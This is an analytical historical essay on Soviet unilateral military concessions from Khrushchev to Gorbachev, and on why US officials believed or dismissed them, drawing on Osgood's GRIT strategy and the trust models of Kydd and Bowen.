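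At the Berlin conference in early 1954, Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov refused to withdraw Soviet troops from Austria until the four powers had settled the future of Germany. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that this was "a clear revelation of Soviet intention." A year later Molotov dropped the condition. The Austrian chancellor went to Moscow in April 1955, the Soviets gave way on every disputed issue, and on 15 May the four powers and Austria signed the Austrian State Treaty.

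Western troops left too, so Bowen overstates the case by calling the Soviet withdrawal unilateral. The Soviets did give up their long-standing objection to the treaty and a bargaining chip over Germany.

Dulles admitted that this was the most significant Soviet action since the Second World War, but he attributed it to weakness. Eisenhower thought Germany was "the real target" and that the Soviets wanted West Germans to see neutrality as an alternative to rearming inside NATO. He also suspected they wanted an excuse to move back into Austria later. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw no evidence of a genuine change. The American ambassador in Moscow, Charles Bohlen, doubted that Germany was the basic motive, but his superiors quickly dismissed his view.

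The suspicion about Germany was reasonable. A hostile Soviet Union might well have given up Austria to keep Germany from rearming, and Khrushchev did hope that the treaty would reopen talks on Germany. But Dulles was inconsistent in treating the refusal of 1954 as proof of Soviet intentions and the acceptance of 1955 as evidence only of weakness. If he counted the refusal against the Soviets, he should have trusted them at least a little more after they accepted.

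Prior distrust best explains why the United States did not match the Soviet concession on Austria. Anyone could see whether Soviet troops had left, and the Americans had asked for the treaty. Eisenhower responded in part by meeting the Soviet leaders at Geneva in July 1955, the first such summit in ten years, but he made no comparable concession there.

### The shrinking Soviet army

Khrushchev also announced four cuts in the Soviet armed forces. Nils Lund, a Swedish colonel, reported Khrushchev's own figures for the first three. The totals below are calculated from those figures and the 1955 strength Khrushchev claimed, about 5.76 million.

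| Announced | Size of cut | Strength afterwards, by Khrushchev's count | How American officials explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1955 | 640,000 | 5.12 million | Perhaps only a correction of earlier figures |
| May 1956 | 1,200,000 | 3.92 million | Copying American cuts, and workers for farms and factories |
| January 1958 | 300,000 | 3.62 million | Calming the West after Soviet boasts about missiles, and saving money |
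| January 1960 | 1,200,000 | 2.42 million | Missiles replacing soldiers, and workers for the civilian economy |

Declassified Soviet documents cited by Bowen put the authorized strength in 1955 at 4.8 million, lower than Khrushchev claimed. If that figure and his total for January 1960 are both right, Soviet forces shrank by about 1.2 million between those dates, a little over half of the cut he claimed. They had already shrunk by about 600,000 between Stalin's death and 1955, before he announced any cuts. The Soviet government therefore got no credit for this earlier reduction, and then exaggerated the later ones.

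In 1956, American officials could not tell whether a reported drop in Soviet forces was a real cut or just a more honest count. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, pointed out that the Soviets had never published detailed figures for their forces. Officials therefore had no starting number to compare with.

Khrushchev's government tried hard to make the 1956 cut convincing. Premier Nikolai Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower about it three times. Moscow invited the head of the US Air Force to visit, and the Soviet defense minister told him that the purpose was to strengthen confidence. But on 4 August Eisenhower replied to Bulganin that he doubted such reductions would do much to remove fear.

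Eisenhower thought the Soviet troop cut only imitated what he had already done. The US Army had shrunk from 1.5 million after the Korean War to 1.1 million in 1955, as he relied more on nuclear weapons. Dulles added that the Soviet economy needed the men, and that a government could quickly recall trained soldiers. American intelligence expected the smaller Soviet forces to be more effective on a nuclear battlefield, so the cut would not be a sacrifice.

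In 1955, Khrushchev told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that it disturbed him to spend so much on arms while other tasks waited, and Adenauer passed this on to Eisenhower. In March 1956, Khrushchev told the Danish prime minister that Soviet cuts would "loosen up NATO" by making the alliance harder to justify to voters. Dulles suspected a similar motive.

A concession made partly to save money can still be evidence of benign intentions. In Kydd's model, at a trust of 0.1, country A's opening withdrawal had to be between 20 and 25 tanks. Suppose each withdrawn tank also saves money worth half of what a hostile side loses by withdrawing it. A hostile side then loses half as much by imitating a benign one, so the smallest withdrawal that reveals a benign side doubles to 40 tanks. A benign side saves the same money, so it can now risk withdrawing about 66. Khrushchev's savings therefore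 meant that he had to make larger cuts to show benign intentions, but could also risk larger ones.

The lack of any way to check the Soviet cut seems the best explanation for Eisenhower's reply of August 1956, because a hostile government could have announced any number it liked. Distrust then led officials to assume the worst. Hostile Soviet behavior elsewhere can't explain the reply, because Soviet troops didn't crush the Hungarian uprising until that November, the same month Khrushchev made nuclear threats over the Suez crisis. These events certainly made the later cuts harder to believe, as did Khrushchev's 1958 demand that the Western powers leave West Berlin.

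### Believed but still unanswered

The 1960 cut was a better test because American officials believed it. In *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev* (1959), Khrushchev had proposed to his colleagues cutting 1 to 1.5 million troops even if other countries did nothing in return. When he announced the cut in January, he also became the first Soviet leader to state publicly the total strength of the Soviet forces, 3,623,000. The CIA's *Some Implications of Khrushchev's Speech to the Supreme Soviet* (1960) accepted this figure as substantially correct, although the agency's latest estimate had been 4,265,000. The agency also expected him to carry out the cut unless there was a serious crisis. Over the next year, American intelligence saw the Soviet army fall from 175 divisions to about 140, many of them below full strength.

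This shows how much an initiator can gain just by publishing a baseline. But the United States made no cut in return, and Britain's defense minister told Parliament that the announcement did not call for any changes in British defense (Hansard, 1960).

The CIA believed Khrushchev partly because the cut made "good military sense." Its director, Allen Dulles, brother of the former secretary of state, told the National Security Council that the cut would ease competition between the military and the civilian economy and that it reflected Khrushchev's enthusiasm for missiles. Time's *Russia with Epaulets Off* gave a similar explanation. Allen Dulles drew one reassuring conclusion, that Khrushchev seemed to have ruled out general war as a deliberate policy. But even a hostile government could want fewer soldiers if it expected missiles to replace them.

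Khrushchev had encouraged the Americans to think that the cut carried little risk. American intelligence expected him to have between 140 and 200 intercontinental missiles by 1961, and his boasts supported such estimates. According to Bowen, he had only four ready for use. The cut was therefore riskier than it looked, but he could not say so without admitting how weak his nuclear deterrent was. Osgood wanted the initiator to keep a deterrent and to make its concessions unambiguous, and an initiator who is bluffing about its deterrent will find it hard to do both.

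The Eisenhower administration also had little wish to reciprocate. In December 1959 Charles Coolidge, a lawyer whom Eisenhower had asked to review arms control policy, advised against letting American forces fall below 2.5 million. He thought that the country needed troops for small wars and that an American reduction without any Soviet proposal would make European allies doubt its commitment to them. A few weeks later Khrushchev announced that he was unilaterally cutting Soviet forces below that level. American officials worried much more about Soviet missiles and Berlin, and the cut did not help them with either.

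The best explanation for why the United States did not match the 1960 cut is that a hostile country seemed likely to give up little by making it, and that the United States did not want to make a similar one. By May the Soviets had shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris had collapsed. Khrushchev suspended the reductions on 8 July 1961, blaming the Western build-up over Berlin, according to Real Time 1960s' *Tough Talk from Khrushchev*.

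### Does the leader have to risk his own position?

Bowen offers another explanation for why officials believe some concessions and not others. An autocrat can make his people or his army bear the burden of a concession, so a step that requires a large sacrifice from his country may require none from him. Officials on the other side therefore look for signs that he has put his own power at risk, for example by angering generals who could help to remove him. If they think weakness at home forced him to act, they give him no credit, because he did not choose to risk anything.

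This usefully refines Kydd's model, which treats each country as a single player with a single set of costs. But a leader who takes too great a risk may seem likely to lose power soon, and then the other side has no reason to rely on his policy. Bowen finds this worry in American reactions to Gorbachev's force cuts of 1988.

To test the theory, he chose nine Soviet attempts at reassurance after Stalin's death, of which three involved nuclear arms control, three involved troop cuts and three were efforts to reduce the risk of conflict. He used archives to establish what Soviet leaders intended, then traced how the US president and his main advisers interpreted each move. He counted a move as successful if they believed it was a sincere attempt at reassurance, whether or not they responded.

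By his account, American officials believed five of the nine: the two rounds of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I and SALT II), the troop cuts of 1960 and 1988, and the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which the Soviets accepted human rights commitments. They disbelieved the Austrian treaty, the 1956 troop cut, a disarmament proposal of May 1955 and a 1972 agreement on how the superpowers should behave. He finds that officials generally believed the Soviets when they saw a Soviet leader taking a political risk. The main exception is the 1972 agreement, which the Nixon administration largely ignored despite Soviet efforts to show such a risk.

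The cases from the 1950s support Bowen's theory only weakly. In April 1956 Khrushchev asked Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser, what the United States would do if the Soviet Union cut a million men from its forces. When Stassen doubted that the Soviet military would agree, Khrushchev replied that the government "would handle its generals." Stassen had therefore heard that Khrushchev was ready to overrule the army, but the administration still dismissed the cut a few weeks later. Bowen answers that officials doubted the size of the cut and thought economic weakness had forced it. But his summaries of the 1956 cut and the Austrian treaty record limited support or none for his theory, and full support for the rival view that officials judged each move by what they already believed.

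The 1960 cut seems to support Bowen's argument better, since Khrushchev planned to dismiss 250,000 officers and the army was furious. But the reasons Allen Dulles and the CIA gave for believing Khrushchev were mostly about how the cut would benefit the Soviet Union. People can believe that a rival will do something because it suits him without trusting him any more than before. Bowen acknowledges that officials remained wary of Soviet intentions after 1960. His measure of success therefore includes cases in which trust may hardly have changed.

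He also classifies the cases inconsistently. In an appendix listing all the Soviet moves he considered, he marks the Austrian treaty as a success and the 1960 cut and SALT II as failures, the reverse of how he classifies them in his chapters. He may be measuring something different in the appendix, such as whether relations improved. If its labels are correct, four of the nine cases count against the theory. The theory is still a sensible account of what makes a concession costly to a leader, but these cases don't establish that officials decide this way.

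### More than 18 months without a Soviet test

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On 29 July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests for five months, starting on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to do the same.

In January 1986, Gorbachev extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests by three months. In March he offered to continue it for as long as the United States did not test, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains*. The United States did test, but in May, after the Chernobyl accident, he renewed the moratorium until August. He then extended it to 1 January 1987 and challenged President Ronald Reagan to sign a test ban at their next summit, according to the newspaper's *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. By the Soviet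 government's count, the United States conducted 23 tests during the moratorium.

Gorbachev also addressed the old problem of inspection. In a letter to Reagan of 5 December 1985, described in Time, he said that American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating if the United States joined the halt in nuclear testing. He repeated the offer of on-site verification in March 1986. In July, American scientists working for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, set up earthquake sensors near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk.

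Reagan's officials gave several reasons for refusing to join the Soviet test moratorium. The White House recalled that the Soviets had ended an earlier moratorium in 1961 with some 40 explosions in a few weeks (Reagan Library, 1985). This was a little unfair, since Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, but the doubt was reasonable. The White House also said that as long as the country needed nuclear weapons to deter attack, it had to test them to keep them safe, reliable and effective (Reagan Library, 1986). Its spokesman added that the Soviets had made rapid gains in nuclear weapons.

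Missile defense was another obstacle. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. rejects arms test ban extension* reported that when Reagan turned down the January extension, his officials said they would go ahead with the Strategic Defense Initiative. Weapons under study for the program included a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which nobody could develop without tests.

The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing ended much as its planners intended. On 8 December 1986, seven senior Soviet officials, including the foreign and defense ministers, warned the leadership in a secret memorandum that extending it might harm Soviet security while the Americans kept testing (*Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, 1986, Wilson Center). They proposed resuming tests only after the first American test of 1987 and offering to stop again whenever the United States did. Owens (1987)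 reports in *U.S. Nuclear Testing* that the United States conducted its first test of the year on 3 February and the Soviet Union followed three weeks later.

### Why Reagan refused

At first the Soviet halt in nuclear testing seemed to require little sacrifice. *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that Gorbachev had stopped only after finishing his tests for 1985. If so, even a hostile government could easily have paused for five months. This explanation is less convincing for the summer of 1986, after the Soviet Union had gone a year without testing while the United States continued. The secret memorandum shows that Soviet officials considered the sacrifice real by December.

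The difficulty of verification doesn't explain the American refusal to stop testing either. On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev offered to allow inspectors, and two weeks later the White House called verification "quite separate" from the question of a moratorium. If verification had been the main obstacle, his offer should at least have changed the terms of the refusal. The Soviet war in Afghanistan surely added to American distrust, but officials did not give it as a reason for continuing to test.

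The most likely explanation is that the administration did not want a test ban. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons* quotes Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, as calling letting nuclear weapons become unreliable "an insane way to seek nuclear disarmament." If testing was necessary for as long as deterrence was, Reagan would have refused to stop testing even if he had been fully convinced of Gorbachev's good intentions.

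Distrust probably mattered too, but it was less uniform than in Dulles's time. In April 1986, Gorbachev complained to visiting members of Congress that Americans dismissed his proposals as propaganda instead of testing him by accepting one. Yet according to the National Security Archive, Reagan's diaries show that he at first reacted positively to the broader disarmament program Gorbachev had announced in January. Reagan was willing to consider very large changes, but he did not want to begin by stopping nuclear tests.

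Bowen did not include the test halt among his nine cases, and it is hard to fit into his theory. The defense minister's signature on the December memorandum suggests that Gorbachev faced some pressure from the military to resume testing. But the reasons American officials gave in public had nothing to do with how secure he was in office. Seeing him take a serious political risk would not have made their warheads any more reliable without tests.

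Gorbachev followed several of Osgood's rules. He announced his halt to nuclear testing in advance, invited a response and persisted through repeated refusals. But he asked for a specific response, an end to American testing, although Osgood had advised leaving the form of the response open. He also kept renewing the same concession instead of offering one in a different field. Under his terms, the United States had no obvious way to encourage him while continuing its own tests.

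### What the Soviets gained anyway

Khrushchev's troop cuts brought the Soviet Union some benefit whatever the Americans did, because the discharged soldiers could work on farms and in factories. This payoff independence is useful to an initiator, who can keep making concessions that are worthwhile even without a response. It also gave the Americans their best reason to ignore the cuts, since the Soviet Union had grounds to make them anyway.

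Evidence that Khrushchev's concessions won over foreign publics is harder to find. *Interviews with Citizens of the Federal Republic on the Soviet Peace Initiative*, broadcast in January 1960 by the East German news program Aktuelle Kamera, showed West Germans praising his latest troop cut. But East German television chose whom to show, and West Germany stayed in NATO and continued to rearm.

Gorbachev had more success with his halt to nuclear testing. Time's *Disarming Tiff* described an "unexpected public relations advantage" for the Soviets within weeks of the first American refusal. By April 1987, Owens reports, Congress was considering a bill to deny money for any test larger than one kiloton. Members of Congress had been pressing for a test ban before Gorbachev acted, so he was not solely responsible for the bill. Soviet officials wrote in their memorandum that the halt had been of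 great political importance despite the American refusal. They planned to keep the number of tests in 1987 close to its earlier level to preserve that benefit.

Such gains make a concession less convincing to the government it is meant to reassure. The same officials recommended broadcasting their announcement late in the week, when Western newspapers covered world events most fully. Analysts at FBIS (1986), the American agency that monitored foreign broadcasts, had concluded that Gorbachev's August extension was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. The analysts were at least partly right. Osgood wanted world opinion to put pressure on a government that did not respond, but a hostile initiator can benefit from that pressure as much as a benign one. The more approval a step wins abroad, the more the initiator must give up in other ways for the step to be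 good evidence of its intentions.

Verification may have been the more lasting gain. Reagan's officials had wanted better ways to check compliance with two unratified treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground tests. In November 1987 the two governments began talks that dealt with this first and left a complete ban for later. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Gorbachev's earlier offers of inspection probably made this easier, though his wider change of policy might have led to it without the halt. He had also accepted an agenda much closer to Reagan's, in which neither side had to stop testing.

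## Gorbachev's force reductions and the end of the Cold War

On 7 December 1988, less than two years after his halt to nuclear testing ended, Gorbachev made a much larger concession. He told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, whatever happened in arms negotiations.

In *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)* (1988), Gorbachev also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991. In all, 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave those countries, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units. The divisions that stayed would lose many of their tanks and become "unambiguously defensive." Across Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, the cuts came to 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat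 aircraft, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), a joint assessment by American intelligence agencies.

The cut of 500,000 troops was less impressive than it sounded. It was about a tenth of Soviet forces, and fewer than half of the troops being cut faced NATO. The total also included 60,000 from the southern Soviet Union, who the National Intelligence Council thought were probably soldiers coming home from Afghanistan anyway.

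The tank withdrawals were better evidence of Gorbachev's intentions. NATO's main fear was that Soviet tanks in Eastern Europe would drive into West Germany with little warning. The House Armed Services Committee's *Status of the Soviet Union's Unilateral Force Reductions* (1989) put Soviet forces in Eastern Europe at 10,800 tanks and 565,000 troops. The planned withdrawal grew to 5,300 tanks when the Soviets included Poland. It would remove about half the tanks but only 9% of the troops. A government planning an attack would want to keep its tanks and river-crossing units near the border, and one that only wanted to save money could have sent home more soldiers instead.

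### Why Gorbachev did not wait for a treaty

Soviet officials had planned to trade these cuts for Western ones. In December 1987, Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. Gorbachev hoped to follow it quickly with a treaty halving long-range nuclear weapons, but by the summer of 1988 he could see that this would have to wait for the next US president.

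Soviet records published in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) show how the plan changed. In June Georgy Arbatov, who advised Soviet leaders on the United States, cautiously suggested a unilateral step such as a large cut in tanks. He thought it would impress Europeans and make quick progress with the new administration more likely. In September Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, advised Gorbachev to meet the president-elect as early as possible, perhaps during a visit to the United Nations.

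By the end of October Gorbachev had decided to make the cuts unilaterally. He told his advisers that the speech should be "Fulton in reverse," meaning it should undo Winston Churchill's 1946 "Iron Curtain" speech in Fulton, Missouri.

Under Osgood's GRIT strategy, an initiator who gets no answer continues with steps of about the same risk. Gorbachev instead took a bigger risk, because his earlier initiatives had gone unanswered and he was afraid of losing momentum. He could take that risk because the Soviet Union kept its nuclear deterrent and would still have more tanks than NATO.

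Gorbachev was less willing to reveal how large his military was. On 3 November, when he presented the plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, he did not give the size of the cuts. He also warned that if the government published its military spending, which he put at over twice the American level, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell." In late December he again opposed publishing such figures. Khrushchev had made his 1960 cut more believable by stating the total strength of his forces, but Gorbachev feared that a full account would make the Soviet Union look more threatening.

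Gorbachev had also done little to win over the officers who would carry out the cuts. A small circle of advisers had prepared the speech. One of them, Anatoly Chernyaev, urged him on 10 November to provide for the many officers who would have to retire early or move into temporary housing. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Gorbachev never fully followed this advice, and they link the officers' frustration to the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

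### Why NATO could not match the cuts

On 25 May 1989 the British government told Parliament that the East had three times as many tanks and artillery pieces as NATO, and would still have 2.4 times as many after the cuts. Its lead in aircraft would shrink from 2.1:1 to 1.8:1. The government said the cuts did not call for any unilateral NATO response because a sizable imbalance would remain (Hansard, 1989).

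A benign NATO that matched Gorbachev's cuts tank for tank would have made itself less safe than it was before his concession. Suppose the East has 300 tanks and the West has 100. If the East removes 60, the ratio falls from 3:1 to 2.4:1. If the West then removes the same proportion of its own, 20 tanks, the ratio returns to 3:1. If the West instead removes 60, it has 40 tanks against 240, and the ratio rises to 6:1.

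Osgood allowed the responder to answer with a different kind of step, so this does not explain why the West did so little in other fields. It could have moved faster on long-range nuclear weapons, where the two sides were much more evenly matched, or relaxed its restrictions on trade. An obvious next step for the Soviets was to withdraw more of their launchers for short-range missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. The British government noted that their planned reductions would withdraw only 24 of 1,608.

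### Bush takes his time

The speech surprised American intelligence. Analysts had predicted in a November 1988 estimate that the Soviets would prefer to negotiate mutual cuts, since trading reductions made more sense than making them for nothing in return. They thought Moscow might make a unilateral gesture for political effect, such as withdrawing some troops from Hungary.

Doug MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke. He had just called a rumor of very large cuts plausible but unfounded. When the news arrived, he admitted that if his office had predicted a week earlier that Gorbachev would cut 500,000 troops, "we would have been told we were crazy." He said they had struggled to get people to consider even a cut of 50,000 or 60,000.

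Gorbachev met Reagan and the president-elect, George H. W. Bush, on Governors Island in New York harbor that afternoon. Reagan said that what he had heard of the speech sounded good. Bush said he would need a little time to review the issues, and in February he ordered a review of American foreign policy. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that the speech, a largely rhetorical flourish, had created a "heady atmosphere of optimism." Scowcroft opposed an early summit because he thought Gorbachev would use this optimism to weaken Western resolve.

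The Heritage Foundation's reaction was typical of skeptics outside government. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the foundation asked whether the 500,000 personnel to be cut would be combat troops or construction brigades, and noted that the Soviet Union would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States. In *Balancing the Risks and Opportunities of Arms Control in Europe*, Holmes (1989) told a House subcommittee in May 1989 that the Soviets were building over 3,500 tanks a year, and complained that 75% of West Germans already saw no Soviet military threat.

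In April 1989, the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Policy Toward the West* recorded a disagreement among American intelligence analysts. Some thought Gorbachev's policies were mostly tactical and Moscow might well become combative again once its economy recovered. Others thought he had fundamentally changed how the Soviet Union understood its interests.

Their disagreement about the economy affected how much they could learn from the cuts. Suppose two analysts both put the chance that the Soviet government is benign at 30%, and both think that 90% of benign governments in its position would make such cuts. The first thinks 60% of hostile governments would also make them, to gain time for economic recovery, while the second thinks only 10% would. The first should raise his estimate to 39% and the second hers to 79%. Better proof that the tanks were leaving would not settle this disagreement,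 because both analysts already assume the cuts are real.

### Counting the tanks

The administration still needed to know whether Gorbachev was keeping his promises. By 1 September 1989, about a third of the way through the two-year period that began in January, the National Intelligence Council estimated the following:

| | Promised cut | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank divisions in Eastern Europe | 6 | 3 | 50% |
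| Tanks in Eastern Europe | 5,300 | up to 2,800 | about 50% |
| Tanks from the Atlantic to the Urals | 10,000 | about 1,600 | 16% |
| Artillery from the Atlantic to the Urals | 8,500 | about 1,400 | 16% |
| Combat aircraft from the Atlantic to the Urals | 800 | about 530 | 66% |

More tanks had left Eastern Europe than had left the larger region because the Soviets were using most of the withdrawn tanks to replace older models in the western Soviet Union instead of destroying them. On 18 January Gorbachev had said that half of the 10,000 tanks would be destroyed and half converted to civilian use. Over the next four months his generals variously described plans to scrap them, store them, turn them into bulldozers or use them for target practice. In May the chief of the General Staff said Moscow reserved the right to keep them.

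Members of the House Armed Services Committee visited Soviet units in East Germany and the western Soviet Union in August 1989. Gorbachev had promised to withdraw the six tank divisions whole, but the members found that the Soviets were transferring each division's infantry regiment to a division that was staying and taking a tank regiment in exchange. This exchange broke the promise, but it meant that each departing division took about 375 tanks with it instead of 320. It also left behind hundreds of infantry fighting vehicles, and experts told the committee that the reorganized divisions might need another 1,800 to 2,500. Some artillery battalions seemed to be growing from 18 guns to 24.

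A Soviet officer also used a simulated exercise at a military academy to explain the new defensive doctrine to the visitors. He said that if an enemy broke through and a first counterstrike failed, Soviet forces would launch what could be called a counteroffensive, but that they had no plans to cross state borders. The House Armed Services Committee reported that its delegation was unconvinced.

Several experts who traveled with the delegation attributed the contradictions to military resistance, though they could also have been a deliberate attempt to get more credit than the cuts deserved. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had opposed unilateral cuts throughout 1988. Gorbachev imposed them anyway, and the officers who had to carry them out tried to keep as much military strength as they could. This supports Osgood's rule that every branch of government follow the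 new policy, since the other side cannot easily tell whether a general is resisting the policy or the leader is being dishonest.

Despite the broken promises, the National Intelligence Council concluded that the withdrawal was real and would significantly weaken Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. The committee agreed that the tank cuts would make a large attack much harder, although the remaining forces could still carry out smaller ones. Some Western specialists thought the Soviet army would have moved toward fewer tanks and more infantry anyway, because NATO's antitank weapons had improved. The committee doubted this because the Soviets had kept building tanks at a high rate until at least early 1989, and could have added infantry and artillery without giving up the tanks.

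### From unilateral cuts to a treaty

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had begun talks on conventional forces in Vienna in March 1989. The Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Agenda for the Conventional Forces Reduction Talks* (1989) explained that the aim was a treaty with equal ceilings for both sides. This suited NATO because the Warsaw Pact had more weapons and would have to give up more.

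In May Gorbachev told Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, that the Warsaw Pact would propose deeper conventional cuts, and announced a unilateral reduction in short-range nuclear weapons. Later that month Bush made his first major initiative, proposing that both alliances cut conventional arms and that the United States and the Soviet Union reduce their troops in Europe. Gorbachev's concessions had put Bush under pressure to respond, but he offered to negotiate instead of removing any American weapons first.

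The two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Soviet Union alone had about 44,000 there at the start of 1989, including those in storage. The treaty also required inspections and set rules for disposing of surplus weapons, which the unilateral cuts had lacked. The Soviets could still keep tanks outside the treaty area. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow Arms for Arms Control* cited private industry sources who said Moscow had already moved many of the withdrawn tanks beyond the Urals for this reason.

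By the time of the treaty, revolutions in Eastern Europe had changed the military balance more than any Soviet withdrawal had. In April 1990 the National Intelligence Council's *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact* reported that Moscow could not rely on its allies' forces and would have to question whether it could bring reinforcements through countries that were now openly hostile. A Soviet attack had already become very difficult before the treaty made it harder.

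Savranskaya and Blanton blame Bush for losing at least a year of possible arms reductions. Their documents show that Gorbachev was eager to move quickly, and Bush's delay did do harm. But the documents cannot show that the two governments would have settled the details of a complicated nuclear treaty if Bush had been more enthusiastic. The US Navy, for example, had been resisting limits on its cruise missiles.

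### Did military concessions change American minds?

Kydd argues that Gorbachev reassured the West through military and foreign policy concessions that a hostile government would have been unlikely to make. He regards the INF Treaty as the first important one and argues that later concessions added to the trust it created. The tank withdrawals fit this account well because they took away one of the Soviet Union's main means of threatening Western Europe.

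However, Reagan's view of the Soviet Union had softened before Gorbachev's 1988 speech, so the speech cannot explain that change. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. When a reporter asked him about this in Moscow in May 1988, six months before Gorbachev announced the troop cuts, he said he had been talking about "another time, another era." The INF Treaty came early enough to have influenced Reagan, but he had to trust Gorbachev somewhat before he would sign it.

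In *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998), the political scientist Alan Collins examined whether Gorbachev used Osgood's strategy and whether it helped end the Cold War. Jason Ralph replied in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) that GRIT had undoubtedly helped end the military conflict, but that Collins's explanation was incomplete because it neglected ideology and the American wish to see the Soviet Union adopt liberal values. Ralph argued that American officials held back partly because they doubted that Gorbachev could carry out his aims, even if the aims were good.

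In *Reply*, Collins (1999) answered that many officials had also doubted the aims. He thought the Reagan administration had accepted Soviet concessions without reciprocating, believing that its own toughness had produced them. If so, concessions meant to show that pressure was unnecessary had encouraged more pressure.

Collins also doubted that American leaders needed the Soviet Union to become liberal, since the United States had worked closely with authoritarian governments throughout the Cold War. But most of those governments were anti-communist, so their domestic policies had reassured Washington that they were on its side. Washington's tolerance of dictatorships therefore doesn't show that it ignored what a communist government did at home.

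Whether Gorbachev used GRIT depends on how strictly one defines it. He announced his steps in advance, made concessions in several fields, persisted for years with little response and kept the means to retaliate. But he enlarged his concessions without waiting for reciprocation, and Collins himself acknowledged that Gorbachev's use of the strategy was "perhaps unconscious."

Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, tried to test the competing explanations statistically. They scored reported Soviet actions toward the United States for each month from 1948 through 1989, adding up cooperative actions and subtracting hostile ones. After allowing for American behavior, they found that the Soviet score rose by about 35 points when Gorbachev took power. No other change of Soviet leader had a lasting effect. They found no significant additional effect in the months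 when Gorbachev announced major unilateral steps.

The finding by Schneider and colleagues is weaker evidence against GRIT than it appears. They measured how the Soviets behaved, whereas GRIT is supposed to change what the other side believes. They also counted each initiative only in the month it was announced, although trust might grow slowly as the initiator carries out its promises. They acknowledged that their scoring system may give little weight to unspoken bargaining. The study also suggests that Gorbachev's whole foreign policy was more cooperative than his predecessors', so the Americans could judge him by much more than a few dramatic speeches.

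### Economic decline

Many scholars think Gorbachev made concessions because the Soviet Union could no longer afford the Cold War. American intelligence agencies similarly thought the force cuts were meant mainly to help the economy by moving resources out of defense. Their estimate, which the CIA later published, reported Soviet plans to reduce military spending by 14.2% and arms production by 19.5% over two years.

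Economic decline explains much of why Gorbachev wanted to cut his forces, but much less of why he made the particular concessions he did. In *Power, interests and trust*, Forsberg (1999) compared his decisions on Germany and the Kurile Islands, which Japan wanted back. Gorbachev let Germany reunify inside NATO but refused to return the islands. Japan was about as powerful as West Germany and could also offer economic help, and the Soviet Union had much more at stake in Germany. If weakness were the whole explanation, he should have found it easier to give up the islands.

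Forsberg thinks the difference was that Soviet and West German leaders had developed trust through personal contacts, while Soviet and Japanese leaders had not. That may be part of it, but East Germany was also collapsing, so Gorbachev could have kept Germany divided only at great risk, whereas he could keep the islands by doing nothing.

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth explain the end of the Cold War mainly by Soviet material decline. English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objected that they neglected the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. Suri, in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, argues that a persuasive explanation has to include both leaders and broader economic and social changes. This seems right, since economic trouble gave Gorbachev a reason to change course but didn't determine how far he would go.

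Soviet economic decline also does not explain why the Americans came to trust Gorbachev. If anything, it gave them a reason not to, because even a hostile government might want a rest from the arms race when its economy was in decline. The decline may still have made them less afraid, since a weaker Soviet Union was less dangerous whatever its leaders wanted.

### Reform at home

American leaders saw Gorbachev's domestic reforms before they saw his troop cuts. In December 1986 he allowed the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, to return from internal exile. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, later wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest skeptics. Over the next two years many more Soviet Jews received permission to emigrate, newspapers published criticism they could not have printed before, and the government legalized some private business.

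McManus and her coauthors argue that such reforms give a rival little to exploit, which, according to Penn State, often makes them more useful than arms reductions for building trust. The history fits this argument. If Gorbachev withdrew tanks, he had to worry about how NATO would use its improved position. But NATO could do little to exploit Sakharov's return to Moscow, and Gorbachev expected greater openness to reduce corruption at home whatever Washington did.

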